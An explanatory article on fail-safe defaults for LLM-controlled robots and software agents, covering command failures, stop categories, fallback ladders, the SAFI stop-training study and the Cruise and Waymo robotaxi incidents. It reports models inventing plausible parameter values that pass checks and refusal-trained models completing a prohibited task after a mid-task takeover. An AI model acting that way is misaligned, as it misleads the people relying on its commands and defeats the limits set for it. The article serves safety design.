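# Fail-safe defaults for AI agents and robots: what to do when a command is invalid, late or incomplete

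## Background: how a command reaches the world and where it can fail

A fail-safe default is what a system does when it has no valid, current command. The idea is older than computers. On a train, air pressure holds the brakes off, so a split brake line stops the train even if the driver does nothing. Engineers now need equivalents for robots and software agents in which a language model picks the next action. A software agent is a program that carries out a task by calling other programs, such as a customer database or a mail server.

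The model outputs text or numbers, which other software reads and checks before a wheel turns or an email is sent. Any of these steps can fail. When one does, the software further along still affects what happens, even if it sends no command. The effect of sending no command depends heavily on what that software controls.

Two imaginary systems illustrate the difference. One is a robot with a wheeled base and an arm. The base has a top speed of 1.0 m/s and can brake at 1 m/s², so stopping from full speed takes one second and v²/2a = 0.5 m. The arm's controller expects a new command every 20 ms, so it goes through 50 cycles in that second.

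The other is a software agent that must create a customer record, activate it and send one welcome email. Nothing here has momentum, so if the agent pauses for a minute between two calls, the record stays the same unless somebody else changes it. But nobody can take back the email once it is sent, whereas a robot that has driven too far can usually reverse.

### The control stack

The control stack is the chain from model output through parsing, checking and planning to the controller or tool that acts. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (2026), a survey of security threats, divides a robot's stack into a language-model planner, a translation module that turns the plan into function calls or motor commands, and the hardware that executes them. The planner then receives new information about the robot's state, so it can detect a failed step and correct the plan.

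The layers run at different speeds. The survey *AI Agent Systems* (2026) notes that language models cannot always respond within the strict time limits of real-time control. Designers therefore tend to leave continuous control to a conventional or separately trained controller below the model. In the example robot, that controller would issue an arm command every 20 ms while the model determines what the arm should do next.

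"Planner" has more than one meaning in this literature. Often it means the language model, which puts the steps in order. In other systems it means a separate program that takes a goal from the model and computes a path for the robot's base or arm. Either kind of planner can fail to produce a plan.

A system can check commands at several points. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (2026) describes a validator for Blocksworld, a standard planning problem about stacking blocks, which approves a plan only if it obeys the rules and reaches the goal. The robot executes only valid plans, however often the LLM proposes invalid ones. A filter works later, at the moment of execution, and changes an unsafe action instead of rejecting the whole plan. It can block only the violations that its model of the system predicts. A runtime monitor checks the system while the action is under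 way. If the system comes close to a violation, the monitor hands control to a fallback, which is the action or controller that takes over when the normal command is unusable. The monitor has to switch early enough for the fallback to work, which for the example robot means at least half a metre before an obstacle.

Joy (2026), in *Alpha*, built a stack of this kind in simulation. The simulator passes a snapshot of block positions to Llama-3, an open-weight language model. The model writes a plan in JSON, a text format made of named fields, that lists steps such as moving to a position, gripping and releasing. A schema check confirms that the required fields are present. A controller converts target positions into joint angles, the arm and gripper move, and a monitor checks contact forces 240 times a second. Joy injected faults into the observations, the written plan, the target positions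 and the grip.

### What can go wrong at each layer

Malformed output is the failure at the top of the stack. Software cannot parse it, or it breaks the required structure, lacks a parameter or holds an impossible value. *An Explainable Agentic AI Framework for Distribution System Load Restoration* (2026), in which language-model agents choose how to restore supply on a power grid, lists these failures: the call to the model fails, the model returns no text, the JSON is invalid, the reply selects an option by a number that does not exist, or it names an action outside the permitted set. A JSON parser would accept the last two, which only a check against the actual list of options can catch.

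A missing parameter is easy to spot when the field is absent, but much harder when the model has filled the gap. Joy produced cases of the first kind by deleting the fields that held the action, the target or the block. *Physical Agentic AI* (2026), which tests a language model that directs a crew of robots, reports that the model replaces a value it cannot tie to anything real with a plausible one, and that the invented value passes simple checks on names. The customer agent could likewise invent an email address that is correctly formatted but may belong to a stranger.

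The command then reaches the validator, which may reject it or crash. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), a design that checks whether a robot's mission has proper authorization, rejects the command in both cases. Missing fields and expired missions lead to rejection, as do registry errors and exceptions inside the policy checker. The design also warns against letting the controller run the model's raw action when the authorization program has crashed. This can happen wherever a command can reach the motors without passing through the check.

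*Physical Agentic AI* tested a system on eight faulty missions in a simulator, with enforcement of its checks switched off. The system dispatched all eight faulty steps, and six of them moved a robot. Robots that the system had marked as unavailable still received orders, and a rover kept driving towards an out-of-bounds destination until the mission's 300-second limit ran out. The other two steps caused no motion only because the navigation service, a lower layer, rejected their malformed goals. Eight cases are too few to show how often such faults occur, but they show that a faulty plan can cause physical motion when checks are not enforced.

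Planner failure means that the system gets no usable plan. A path-finding program may find no route, or a safety check may reject every candidate plan. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) formalizes the second case, in which the set of admissible actions is empty, the selection rule has no solution, "and the system must act anyway".

A late, or stale, command has no error in its text and was valid when the model issued it, but the world may have changed since. Joy gave the planner observations that were half a second old. The delay did no harm because the block was sitting on a table and had settled by 2.5 cm in that time, which was within the tolerance of the grasp. The same delay could matter more for the example robot, whose base travels half a metre in half a second.

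Finally, execution can stop partway. In Joy's simulation, the gripper sometimes lost the block after lifting it, so some steps of the plan had taken effect and the rest could not. In software, the connection can drop after the database has created the customer record but before the agent receives confirmation. Such partial execution is awkward because the agent may not know which steps went through.

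Joy's results give some idea of how these faults compare. Joy ran 75 episodes with Llama-3 and 75 matched ones with a scripted planner that follows fixed rules. When plans were not corrupted, both planners succeeded in the same 33 of 60 episodes. With corrupted plans, Llama-3 always failed and the scripted planner always succeeded, but the scripted planner never wrote JSON, so the fault could not affect it. The results do show that the schema check turned each corrupted plan into an empty one, so no malformed target reached the arm and the episode ended with the task undone. The experiment covers one simulated task, with five episodes for each planner at each fault setting.

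*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avizienis et al., 2004) separates content failures, in which the information delivered is wrong, from timing failures, in which it arrives too early or too late. Malformed output and missing parameters are content failures, and a late command is a timing failure. A crashed validator or planner that delivers nothing is a silent failure. The paper also distinguishes failures that the system signals from those it does not, and notes that the detecting mechanism can raise a false alarm or miss a real loss of function. For the design of a fallback, whether a failure is signaled may matter more than its cause. A fallback can respond to broken JSON because the parser reports an error, but an invented email address triggers nothing.

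### Fail-safe and its relatives

Engineers use several terms, with different meanings, for what a system does after a fault. A system that fails closed blocks an action when it cannot complete a check, while one that fails open allows the action. Both terms cover only whether the action is allowed, not what then happens to the machine.

*Fail-Stop Processors* (Schlichting and Schneider, 1983) defines a fail-stop processor as one that halts automatically in response to any internal failure, before the effects of the failure become visible. *Byzantine Generals in Action* (Schneider) adds that other fail-stop processors can detect the halt and can still read a reserved part of the halted processor's storage. These properties make recovery possible, because another machine can detect that it must take over and see how far the work had got. However, halting the processor does not necessarily stop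 the robot. If the computer that steers the base stops sending commands, the base's behavior depends on its motor controller, which might keep it rolling.

Avizienis et al. also distinguish a fail-passive system, whose output sticks at a constant value, from a fail-silent one, which delivers no output. They call a system fail-safe if its failures are, to an acceptable extent, all minor, meaning that the harm they do is about as large as the benefit of correct service. A system that always halts may therefore not be fail-safe, because stopping can be dangerous, as it would be for an aircraft in flight.

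When stopping is not acceptable, designers aim for a fail-operational system, which can keep working after a fault. They usually do this through redundancy. Some aircraft carry three identical units and logic that compares their outputs, so that if one unit fails, the other two can carry on.

### Where "fail-safe defaults" comes from

The phrase "fail-safe defaults" entered computing through security. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) is a tutorial on how a computer with many users can control who reads or changes stored information. It sets out eight design principles, including fail-safe defaults, which is to "base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion". Saltzer and Schroeder credit this principle to a suggestion by E. Glaser in 1965. Under it, the system denies access by default and grants it only under conditions that somebody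 has stated.

The passage that Levchenko (2017) reproduces in *Principles*, for a course in computer security, gives two of their reasons for refusing access by default. In a large system, the designers will think too little about some objects, and refusal is the safer treatment for whatever they overlooked. Also, an error in a list of permissions tends to shut out someone who should have access, which people soon notice, whereas an error in a list of prohibitions tends to let someone in, which may go unnoticed in normal use. The same argument applies directly to a software agent, for which a list of tools that it may call is a safer basis than a list of tools that it may not.

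Saltzer and Schroeder were writing about computer security rather than machinery, and in a footnote they set aside accidental failures of components and programs as matters of "reliability" or "integrity". Smith (2012) observed that security work focused on access control tends to rephrase their principle of fail-safe defaults as "deny by default", and judged that the original wording also suits safety and control systems. He gives the example of a shop's emergency exit, which keeps outsiders from coming in but lets people inside get out when there is a fire.

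Safety and security often conflict when a system fails. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines *fail safe* as a way of ending system functions that prevents damage to data, property and life, though it might still allow a security compromise. It defines *fail secure* as a way of ending them that preserves the secure state, though damage might still follow. By these definitions, an electric lock that opens in a power cut is fail-safe, and one that stays shut is fail-secure. Confusingly, the lock that stays shut is the better match for Saltzer and Schroeder's "fail-safe defaults".

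In the engineering sense, a fail-safe default puts the system in a safe state, which is a condition it can reach from where it is and remain in without causing unacceptable harm. Denying a command achieves this only if the world is already in such a condition. When a database refuses a request to read a file, the file stays as it was and nothing further happens. But if a validator refuses the robot's next command, the base is still moving at 1.0 m/s, and something has to brake it. The software agent has a similar problem if the validator refuses the activation step, because this leaves a customer record that nobody can use.

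*AuthGuard-R* handles the conflict by treating ordinary and emergency actions differently. Ordinary mission actions fail closed. A small set of emergency actions, such as stopping, releasing a dangerous force, returning to a marked safe position or calling for human help, can be authorized in advance so that the robot can still perform them when the gate or the network is down.

### Five responses to an unreadable reply

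Suppose the robot is driving at 1.0 m/s and moving its arm when the model's next reply is cut off. The new base speed is readable, but the arm's target is missing. Suppose also that the software agent has created the customer record, but the reply that should activate the record and send the email is cut off partway through the email address. Each system has at least five options.

| Response | Robot | Software agent |
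|---|---|---|
| Stop | Brake the base to a standstill over 0.5 m and halt the arm | Make no further calls and leave the record inactive |
| Repeat | Keep the last base speed and send the last arm command again | Send the request to create the record again |
| Guess | Fill in a likely arm target, such as the object's last known position | Fill in a likely address, such as one built from the customer's name |
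| Do the readable part | Apply the new base speed and send the arm nothing | Activate the record and send no email |
| Ask | Request a new reply from the model, or help from a person | Request a new reply from the model, or help from a person |

Existing designs combine these fallbacks. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* describes a robot that tries its fallbacks in order until one succeeds. The robot first brakes with a manoeuvre its designers verified beforehand. If that fails, it reverses briefly to the last state in which it had an admissible action, then searches again with more candidate actions and a shorter planning horizon. As a last resort, it requests a human operator.

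The power-grid framework has another option when the model's reply fails, because it already has a set of candidate plans. It chooses among them with a fixed formula instead of the model. Each plan's score is the weighted load it restores plus the number of critical loads, minus violations of voltage and line limits, and the framework selects the plan with the highest score.

Asking is the only response that must always be combined with another, because the system has to do something while it waits for the answer. The customer agent may only need to leave the record inactive in the meantime, but the robot's base travels another metre every second unless something slows it.

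## Choosing the safe state

For many machines, stopping is the right response to an unusable command, but a halt is a safe state only if the system can reach it in time and stay there. The example robot needs half a metre to brake, so it cannot stop in time if it is 20 cm from a staircase. A drone in flight can switch off its motors at once, but it will then fall. The right safe state depends on what the machine is doing when it lacks a usable command, so designers have to work it out for each situation.

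### Working through the operating conditions

Choosing the safe state starts with a list of operating conditions, the combinations of activity, surroundings and equipment in which a command might fail. For the example robot, the list could include driving along an empty corridor, passing through a doorway, descending a ramp, carrying a full cup and pressing a lid onto a jar.

For each entry, the designer asks what happens if the robot stops there and nobody comes for a minute, an hour or a night. In the corridor, very little happens. In the doorway, stopping for a minute is harmless, but stopping for an hour is not if the door is a fire exit. On the ramp, the base rolls away unless it has a brake that works without power. An arm that freezes in place on the lid may keep pressing, which could injure someone whose finger is under it.

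The designer then checks whether the robot can reach the proposed state with the parts that still work. Braking needs the brakes and their controller, but not the language model or the network. Driving to a parking bay also needs a map, a position estimate, working sensors and a clear route. Calling a person needs a network connection and someone free to answer. A fallback is useless if it depends on the part whose failure triggered it. If the camera software has crashed, the robot cannot use the camera to back out of the doorway.

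If the fallback is to brake to a standstill, this check can also limit the robot's speed in normal operation. Suppose the brakes take 0.1 s to engage. The robot then travels vt + v²/2a before it stops, or 0.6 m at full speed. To be able to stop within 20 cm near the staircase, it must already be driving at about 0.54 m/s or less.

The answers differ widely between types of system.

| System | What happens if it just stops | A safer state | What must still work |
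|---|---|---|---|
| Wheeled base indoors | It comes to rest and stays there | At rest, brakes on, clear of doors and exits | Brakes |
| Legged robot | It falls | Sitting or lying down, then power off | Leg motors, balance control, some battery |
| Drone | It drops | Landed on clear ground | Rotors, height and tilt sensors, some battery |
| Car in a moving lane | It blocks the lane | Parked out of traffic | Steering, sensors, a gap and a place to park |
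| Database job | It may keep other jobs waiting | Changes undone and locks released | The database server |

A legged robot's legs fold if it loses power, and it topples if it keeps power but freezes its joints in the middle of a step. If its centre of mass is 0.9 m above the ground, a small lean grows by a factor of about 2.7 every 0.3 s. The fallback therefore has to keep the robot balanced until it has lowered itself, which requires working motors and sensors for another second or two.

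If a drone's rotors stop 20 m up, it hits the ground two seconds later at about 20 m/s. It can hover while it waits, but it must keep enough charge to land. Landing straight down may also be unsafe over a crowd or a road.

For the car, most of the danger comes from other vehicles. A driver following at 30 m/s (108 km/h) who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 m/s² needs 120 m to stop. A car that stops in the lane just over a blind crest may not leave that much room. Stopping on a quiet street at walking pace is usually only a nuisance.

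A database job has no momentum, but pausing it can still block other programs. Databases group changes into transactions, in which either all the changes take effect or none do. If the job pauses with a transaction open, the transaction can hold locks that make other programs wait to change the same records. If the job aborts the transaction instead, the database undoes the changes and releases the locks. The customer agent cannot rely on this rollback, because it makes its changes through separate calls to separate systems.

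### What a stop does with power

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories. They differ in what happens to the power supply of the actuators, which are the motors and other parts that produce motion.

| Stop category | What happens to power | Effect on the example robot |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The machine removes power from the actuators immediately | The base coasts unless brakes engage, and the arm sags unless it has brakes of its own |
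| 1 | The actuators keep power until the machine has stopped, then lose it | The base brakes over half a metre, then its motors switch off |
| 2 | The machine stops under control and the actuators keep their power | The base brakes, and the arm goes on holding its load |

A category 0 stop depends on the fewest parts and works even if the controller has crashed. But afterwards, only friction, gravity and any brakes that engage by themselves can steer or slow the machine. Many industrial arms have such brakes, in which a spring clamps the joint as soon as the current stops. Train air brakes work on the same principle, engaging when air pressure is lost.

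Category 1 suits a machine that needs its motors in order to stop well, such as a legged robot that sits down before it switches off. But the motors and their controller have to work during the stop, so designers often set a time limit after which the power goes off, even if the machine is still moving.

A category 2 stop lets an arm hold a full cup steady without mechanical brakes. It also leaves the machine able to move, so a later controller fault could start it again. A separate monitor can cut the power if the machine moves, but this turns the category 2 stop into a category 0 stop, and the cup may fall. Under the standard, an emergency stop must be category 0 or 1.

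Different parts of one robot may need different stop categories at once. If the example robot stops receiving commands while carrying the cup, its base could make a category 1 stop and its arm a category 2 stop. The gripper's behavior has to be chosen separately. Some grippers spring open when they lose power and others stay locked. The better choice depends on whether the robot is more likely to be holding a glass, which it could drop, or a person's hand, which it could trap.

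The standard has no category for software, but its categories have rough equivalents for a database job. An operator can kill the process at once, let it undo or finish its current transaction before it exits, or pause it while it keeps its connection and locks. Pausing is often the worst option for other users of the database because the job still holds its locks, even though it seems the gentlest.

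None of the categories covers where the machine ends up. A car can make a flawless controlled stop on a level crossing.

### A ladder of fallbacks

When no single fallback suits every condition, a designer can arrange several in order. In *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots*, when the shield has rejected every available action, the robot brakes, reverses, replans and finally calls a human. The shield consists of eight fixed checks covering collisions, joint limits, speed, balance, terrain, stopping distance, contact between the robot's own parts, and forbidden areas.

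The ladder depends on the robot always being able to make a safe stop. To ensure this, the designers verify the braking manoeuvre in advance for every state in which they allow the robot to operate. The stopping-distance check then rejects any action that would leave the robot unable to make that manoeuvre. If the robot can brake now, and each approved action leaves it able to brake, then it can still brake after any number of approved actions.

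The argument depends on how accurately the robot models itself and its surroundings. The paper excludes loads missing from the model, sensor blind spots and non-rigid obstacles. If a heavy box reduces the example robot's braking from 1 m/s² to 0.7 m/s², the robot needs 0.71 m to stop from full speed, and a check that still uses 0.5 m would allow actions that end in a collision.

What the designers have verified also matters. They can show that a robot will stop without hitting anything, but whether it can stay there depends on the location. They need to verify the method again for each new type of robot. This would have to include balance for a legged robot and the traffic that arrives after stopping for a car.

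The order of the steps is also odd. The robot is supposed to try each step until one succeeds, but braking should always succeed if the assumption holds, so the robot would never reach the other three steps. The order makes more sense if braking secures the robot and the remaining steps then try to get it out of the place where it is stuck.

#### Reversing into the past

To reverse, the robot replays its latest movements backwards from a stored record. This is sensible if nothing around it has moved, because the robot has just driven over that ground, which shows that the floor is solid and that its body fits.

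But the path may have changed since it was recorded. Suppose the example robot drives down a corridor at 1.0 m/s with a person walking 1.5 m behind at the same speed. The robot finds no admissible action, brakes and then reverses 1 m. The person may now be standing directly behind it, in space that was empty when the robot passed through. A door may also have swung shut, or the robot may have put down an object that now blocks its way.

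The paper describes no new check of the path before the robot reverses. Its guarantee that every executed action passes the shield covers only actions picked by the normal selection rule, and the ladder starts when that rule has nothing left to pick. The robot would have time for a check, because it has already stopped and the shield takes only 14 ms to evaluate on its own computer. Reversing may still be safe even when no actions are left, because the planner normally proposes only 8 or 16 and reversing may not have been among them. The check would also need a sensor that covers the area behind the robot, which is a harder requirement to meet. Without one, it is safer for the robot to stay where it is and move on to the next step of the ladder.

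#### Replanning and calling for help

If reversing does not help, the robot searches again among more and shorter plans. A shorter plan is easier to approve because less can go wrong in it, and the stopping-distance check still applies at its end. Searching more plans takes longer. On the robot's own computer, the system takes a median of 590 ms to reach a decision with 16 candidates, and most of that time is spent predicting their outcomes at 31 ms each. Doubling the number to 32 would bring the total to about 1.1 seconds. The example robot would travel more than a metre in that time at full speed, so it must stop before searching again.

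In the last step, the robot asks a human to take over by remote control and saves its recent observations for later analysis. Unlike the other steps, this one depends on equipment and people outside the robot.

#### Counting how often it happens

A robot can avoid collisions by never moving. The paper therefore argues that developers should report fallback frequency, meaning how often a robot reaches each step of the ladder, along with how often it collides.

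The paper's results show why the measure is useful. The team ran 600 simulated episodes per configuration on LIBERO-Long, a set of long manipulation tasks. Without a shield, the robot had a collision in 18% of episodes and got stuck in 12%. The shield reduced collisions to 4%, but the robot got stuck in 17% of episodes and used a fallback in 11%. The success rate barely changed, at 55% with the shield and 54% without it. When the team added a learned model to rank the actions that passed the shield, fallbacks fell to 8%, the stuck rate to 9% and collisions to 3%, while success rose to 62%.

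One of the comparison systems picked its actions at random from those that passed the shield. Judged by collisions alone, it did better than a system that ranked its actions well but had no shield, with collisions in 7% of episodes rather than 9%. But it completed just 31% of its tasks and got stuck in 22%.

These percentages combine all four steps, so readers can't tell how many of the 8% were brief stops and how many ended with a call to a human. That matters when deciding how many operators to hire. The team tested the system only in simulation.

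### Teaching a model to stop partway

In the ladder, the fallback sits outside the model, but the model itself can also be trained to produce it. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely* with a vision-language-action model (VLA), which turns camera images and a language instruction into robot actions. They wanted to stop a robot from completing a prohibited task. This problem differs from a missing command, but both raise the question of what a robot should do when it must not continue and is already holding something.

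Developers usually test such a prohibition from the start of a task. Liu and colleagues let the original model begin the task and then handed control to the modified one, either ten control steps after the gripper first started to close or about halfway from there to completion. Several modified models that refused the task at the start finished it after a takeover. One, which had learned to return the arm to its home position, never switched on a stove when it controlled the robot from the beginning, but it did so in 97.5% of runs after the earlier handover and in every run after the later one.

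Leaving a task unfinished did not guarantee safety either. The same home-return model never managed to place a bottle on a rack, and 65% of its halfway takeovers ended in a physical incident such as a dropped object. Returning home may well be a safe default for an empty gripper, but it was often unsafe in this task.

#### How the training works

The team's alternative, State-Aware Fallback Imitation (SAFI), trains the model to hold still. The model uses one observation to predict an action chunk, which is a sequence of future actions. Here a chunk has eight actions, each with six numbers for the motion of the arm and one for the gripper.

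The team replaced the actions in recorded demonstrations of the prohibited task. They set all eight actions in each chunk to no arm motion, which is not necessarily zero in the model's scaled units. For the gripper, they repeated the first command of the original chunk, so it stayed open or closed as it was.

The model then trained on these altered demonstrations and on unaltered demonstrations of permitted tasks. For each set, the training measured the mean absolute difference between the model's actions and the target actions, and it minimized the plain sum of the two errors:

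L = L_fallback + L_retain

Both terms were necessary. Without the fallback term, the model still completed the prohibited task in nearly every run. Without the term for permitted tasks, it learned only to hold still, and its success rate on the tasks it was supposed to keep was 0%.

The training examples also had to include moments after the gripper closed. When trained only on examples from before that point, the model again refused the task at the start but completed 98.7% to 100% of runs after a takeover, so it had apparently learned little about stopping while holding an object. With the same number of examples spread over the whole task, it completed 0.6% of runs after a takeover.

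#### What it achieved and what it cannot guarantee

The original model reached the prohibited goal after 99.7% of takeovers and the SAFI model after 1.3%, averaged over three sets of tasks. The original model had recorded drops, falls or other physical incidents in 12.1% of runs, and the SAFI model had none. Success on permitted tasks fell slightly with SAFI, for example from 99.2% to 96.9% in one set and from 94.2% to 93.1% in another.

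The test recorded no incidents, but it included at most 880 takeovers (11 tasks with two takeover points and up to 40 runs each). Even if the runs were independent, this result would be compatible with a true incident rate of about 0.3%.

One case was also worse than the average. When the model took over halfway through moving a bowl that had stood between a plate and a ramekin, it still put the bowl on the plate in 27.5% of runs. When the team watched for twice as long, this rose to 37.5%, and the gripper was still touching the bowl at the end of only 32.5% of runs. On the same task, a scripted hold, a few lines of code that command no motion, kept hold of the bowl in every run and never put it on the plate.

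If a parser or timer has already established that the robot has no valid command, the scripted hold is simpler and did better in that comparison. The learned hold is more useful when the model has to recognize from the instruction and the scene that it should not act. It cannot help if the model has crashed, because a crashed model can't output the hold.

Liu and colleagues included only tasks in which a scripted hold prevented completion and caused no incident. This is a sound way to choose a fallback, but it means the results don't show what to do when holding still is dangerous. Liu and colleagues mention unstable objects and contact already under way as cases that may need controlled motion, such as putting the object down. They tested one model in a simulator, with one training run per setting.

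### When the fallback itself does harm

Robotaxis have provided real examples of fallbacks that went wrong, and they went wrong in opposite directions.

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human-driven car struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her and braked to a stop. It then tried to pull over while she was underneath, and dragged her about 6 m. In its recall notice the next month, Cruise traced the movement to its collision-detection software, which could make a car pull over after a crash when it should have stayed where it was. The software had mistaken the impact for a side collision. Regulators withdrew the company's permit, and Cruise eventually ceased operations, as Cyprus Mail recounts.

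Pulling over is a reasonable default after a minor crash, because a car that stays in its lane may cause another one. But the software chose whether to stay or move based on how it classified the collision, when it had good reason to be unsure. If a car cannot tell what it has hit, it should probably stay still. Traffic behind is a real risk, but other drivers can see a stationary car with its hazard lights on, while a person trapped underneath can't get out of the way if it moves.

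In the other case, robotaxis from Waymo, which is owned by Alphabet, stayed still during a power cut in San Francisco. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of the city and turned off many of its traffic lights. Waymo programs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns. In some cases a car also asks a remote assistant to confirm that it can go. According to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), the assistant sends advice rather than driving the car, and the car then typically proceeds.

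Waymo (2026) gave its account of the day in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission. Some signals had failed by noon, and for several hours the cars coped well. At about 5 p.m., the number of confirmation requests rose far above normal, and the assistants took longer to answer. The cars waited, some at intersections, and added to the congestion. At about 5:55 p.m., Waymo suspended its service and sped up its efforts to park its cars or return them to their depots.

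The number of requests is not public. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), a blog post from the days after the blackout, mentions a "concentrated spike" but gives no number, and neither does the filing. The company did report that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals on the day of the blackout.

Figures for the stops are better. The filing lists 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. In that period 829 Waymo cars were in the area at some point, so there were nearly two stops per car on average. In more than 96% of cases the car eventually drove on by itself, and in the rest somebody had to retrieve it. Waymo initially claimed that the stoppage data were confidential but later chose to release them.

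The number of retrievals comes from a hearing that a committee of the city's Board of Supervisors held on 2 March 2026. A summary by the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) gives the number as 63 or more, which fits the filing, since 63 is just under 4% of 1,593. The summary also refers to "over 1500 Waymo robotaxis", but that seems to be the number of stops, not cars.

Most of the stops were probably only an annoyance, but SFCTA reports that at least three Waymo cars directly hindered emergency services. They delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout.

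#### Waymo's defence

Waymo argues that the 1,593 stops overstate its effect on traffic because some of the cars were stuck in congestion or behind other stationary vehicles, and some that staff retrieved had already parked out of the way. It also notes that the definition counts only stops in which a car needs outside help, and that nobody can be sure the help was necessary without reviewing each case. These are fair points, but Waymo has not published a breakdown showing how many of the stops they explain.

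The more basic defence is that waiting was the cautious choice. A car that was unsure about a dark intersection stayed put until a person had looked at the situation. This is hard to criticize when one car waits a few seconds. The company says it adopted the confirmation procedure early in its deployment and that the procedure had worked during smaller outages.

According to The Voice of San Francisco, a Waymo manager said at the hearing that the company had not immediately cancelled trips in progress because it wanted riders to reach their destinations safely. He called the delay in communicating with the city unacceptable, and the company apologized.

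The list of operating conditions would have helped here. "Unsure at a dark signal" and "unsure at a dark signal while hundreds of other cars are also unsure" are separate conditions, because a car that waits in the second may wait much longer. San Francisco's transport and fire officials had already flagged dozens of reports of robotaxi standstills before the state approved the expansion of robotaxi services (Fortune, 2025).

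### One cause, many stopped machines

Remote assistance works because cars rarely need it at the same time, and it can fail when many do. As a hypothetical example, suppose a company has 800 cars on the road and each has a 2% chance of asking for help in any given minute. If the requests are independent, the company can expect 16 per minute, with a standard deviation of about 4, and will hardly ever get more than 28. Its 70 assistants, who each take 30 seconds per request, can answer 140 per minute, five times as many as it is likely to need.

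Now a blackout raises each car's chance of making a request to 20%. The company receives 160 requests a minute and can answer 140, so the queue grows by 20 cars a minute. After 14 minutes, 280 cars are waiting, and a car that joins the queue will wait two minutes for an answer. The margin that looked generous has disappeared because the requests are no longer independent. Waiting cars make no further requests, so the queue eventually grows more slowly, but only because much of the fleet is standing still.

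The figure of 70 assistants comes from Waymo, which disclosed at the hearing that it has about that many across Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines, according to The Voice of San Francisco. Waymo declined to give the ratio of assistants to cars. Cyprus Mail put Waymo's fleet at more than 2,500 in December 2025, which would make about 36 cars per assistant, or more if only some assistants are on duty at once.

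The blackout overloaded Waymo's hotline for first responders as well as its remote assistants. The city's emergency department had to call the hotline 31 times about cars in the way, and one member of staff spent 53 minutes on hold. The mayor finally contacted the company's executives directly. The department's director told the hearing that emergency crews had become "a default roadside assistance for these vehicles", and Waymo's filing acknowledges that first responders moved two cars themselves. Some of the work therefore fell to people who had never agreed to do it and were already busy with the blackout.

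The assistants could still communicate with the cars during the blackout, though slowly. A commentary from the Center for Internet and Society at Stanford Law School considers a worse case, in which the local outage also takes down all wireless communication and no remote help can reach the cars. It calls for emergency plans that cover lost communications, overwhelmed assistants and overwhelmed retrieval crews. Philip Koopman, a specialist in autonomous vehicles at Carnegie Mellon University, told Cyprus Mail that an earthquake would have been a real problem and that the blackout was only a warning. He and Missy Cummings of George Mason University want operators to meet further permit requirements once their fleets exceed a certain size, to show they can handle large failures.

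Waymo has made two changes that address the shared cause. An internal alert now goes off when requests about dark signals surge, so that staff can react sooner than in December, when they took almost an hour after the surge to suspend service. The company can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context, so they send fewer confirmation requests. It also told the hearing that it had increased training for its hotline staff and introduced a system for prioritizing problems.

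Marking a region is a sensible way to reduce the load, because the requests it removes all have the same answer. But it also means that cars make some decisions at intersections without the human check they used to request. Whether this is safe depends on how often the assistants used to tell a car to wait, which Waymo has not disclosed. Marking also works only for causes that somebody has anticipated, and a flood or a faulty map update could produce a similar surge of requests with no region marked. Extra staff would help whatever the cause, but the company would not tell the supervisors when it would increase its capacity.

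A more general remedy is to put a time limit on the call for help. If no human answers within, for example, 30 seconds, the car switches to a fallback that needs no human, such as pulling over at the nearest clear kerb while its sensors and steering still work. Waymo did eventually direct its whole fleet to pull over and park, but a limit built into each car would work even if the company were slow to notice the problem or unable to reach the car. The limit would have to exclude situations like the one involving Cruise's car, where any movement could do harm.

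Software agents can have the same problem. Suppose a company runs 500 agents like the one that creates customer records, and each asks a human for approval when its model returns an unusable reply. One employee can normally handle the requests. But if a fault at the model provider makes replies unusable for an hour, all 500 agents may ask at once, and the one urgent request will look like the other 499. People tend to approve things without reading them when they face a queue like that. It would be better for the agents to recognize the shared fault, leave their records inactive and send a single alert.

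Anyone who can bring about the condition that makes a machine stop can also use it to stop the machine on purpose.

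## Checking model output and handling missing parameters

A fallback can take over only after the checks between the model's reply and the controller detect that a command is unusable. These checks must be strict enough to block dangerous commands, but not so strict that the robot keeps stopping for no good reason.

### Seven checks on one speed command

Suppose the example robot is driving down a corridor at 1.0 m/s and needs to slow to 0.3 m/s before a doorway. Its drive command has three numerical fields: `speed` in metres per second, `distance` in metres, and `max_time`, the number of seconds after which the base brakes by itself. The model's reply is

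`{"action": "drive", "speed": "30", "distance": -2, "max_time":`

and it ends there. The first check should already reject it. The table shows what each later check would find if the command somehow got past the ones before it.

| Check | What it finds here | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Complete message | The reply ends in the middle of a field | A complete reply with the wrong content |
| Parsing | The closing brace is missing, so the text is not valid JSON | A field that appears twice with different values |
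| Structure | `max_time` is missing | A value that is present but invented |
| Types and units | `"30"` is text, not a number | A number in the wrong unit |
| Range | 30 m/s is far above the limit of 1.0 m/s | A wrong value inside the range |
| Consistency between fields | The speed is forwards and the distance backwards | Fields that agree with each other but not with the task |
| Permission in the current state | Even at 0.3 m/s, the robot cannot drive 2 m because a person is standing 1.5 m ahead | Anything the sensors do not detect, and any change after the check |

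The order of the checks depends on what each one requires as input. For example, code must have a numeric speed before it can compare that speed with a limit. The check on the current state comes last because its result can be out of date a moment later.

Many model services report whether the model finished its reply or hit a length limit. This is worth checking because a truncated value can still look valid. If an email address ending in .com loses its last letter, the customer agent has a well-formed .co address that may belong to someone else.

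Two parsers can also read the same command differently. If a command contains `speed` twice, first as 0.3 and then as 1.0, one parser may keep the first value and another the last. If the validator uses the first parser and the controller uses the second, the validator will approve 0.3 m/s and the robot will drive at 1.0 m/s. The validator should therefore send the controller the values it has checked, not the original text.

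The structure check should reject unknown fields as well as missing ones. Suppose `max_time` is optional and the model writes `max_tme`. Software that ignores unknown fields will drop the time limit without reporting an error.

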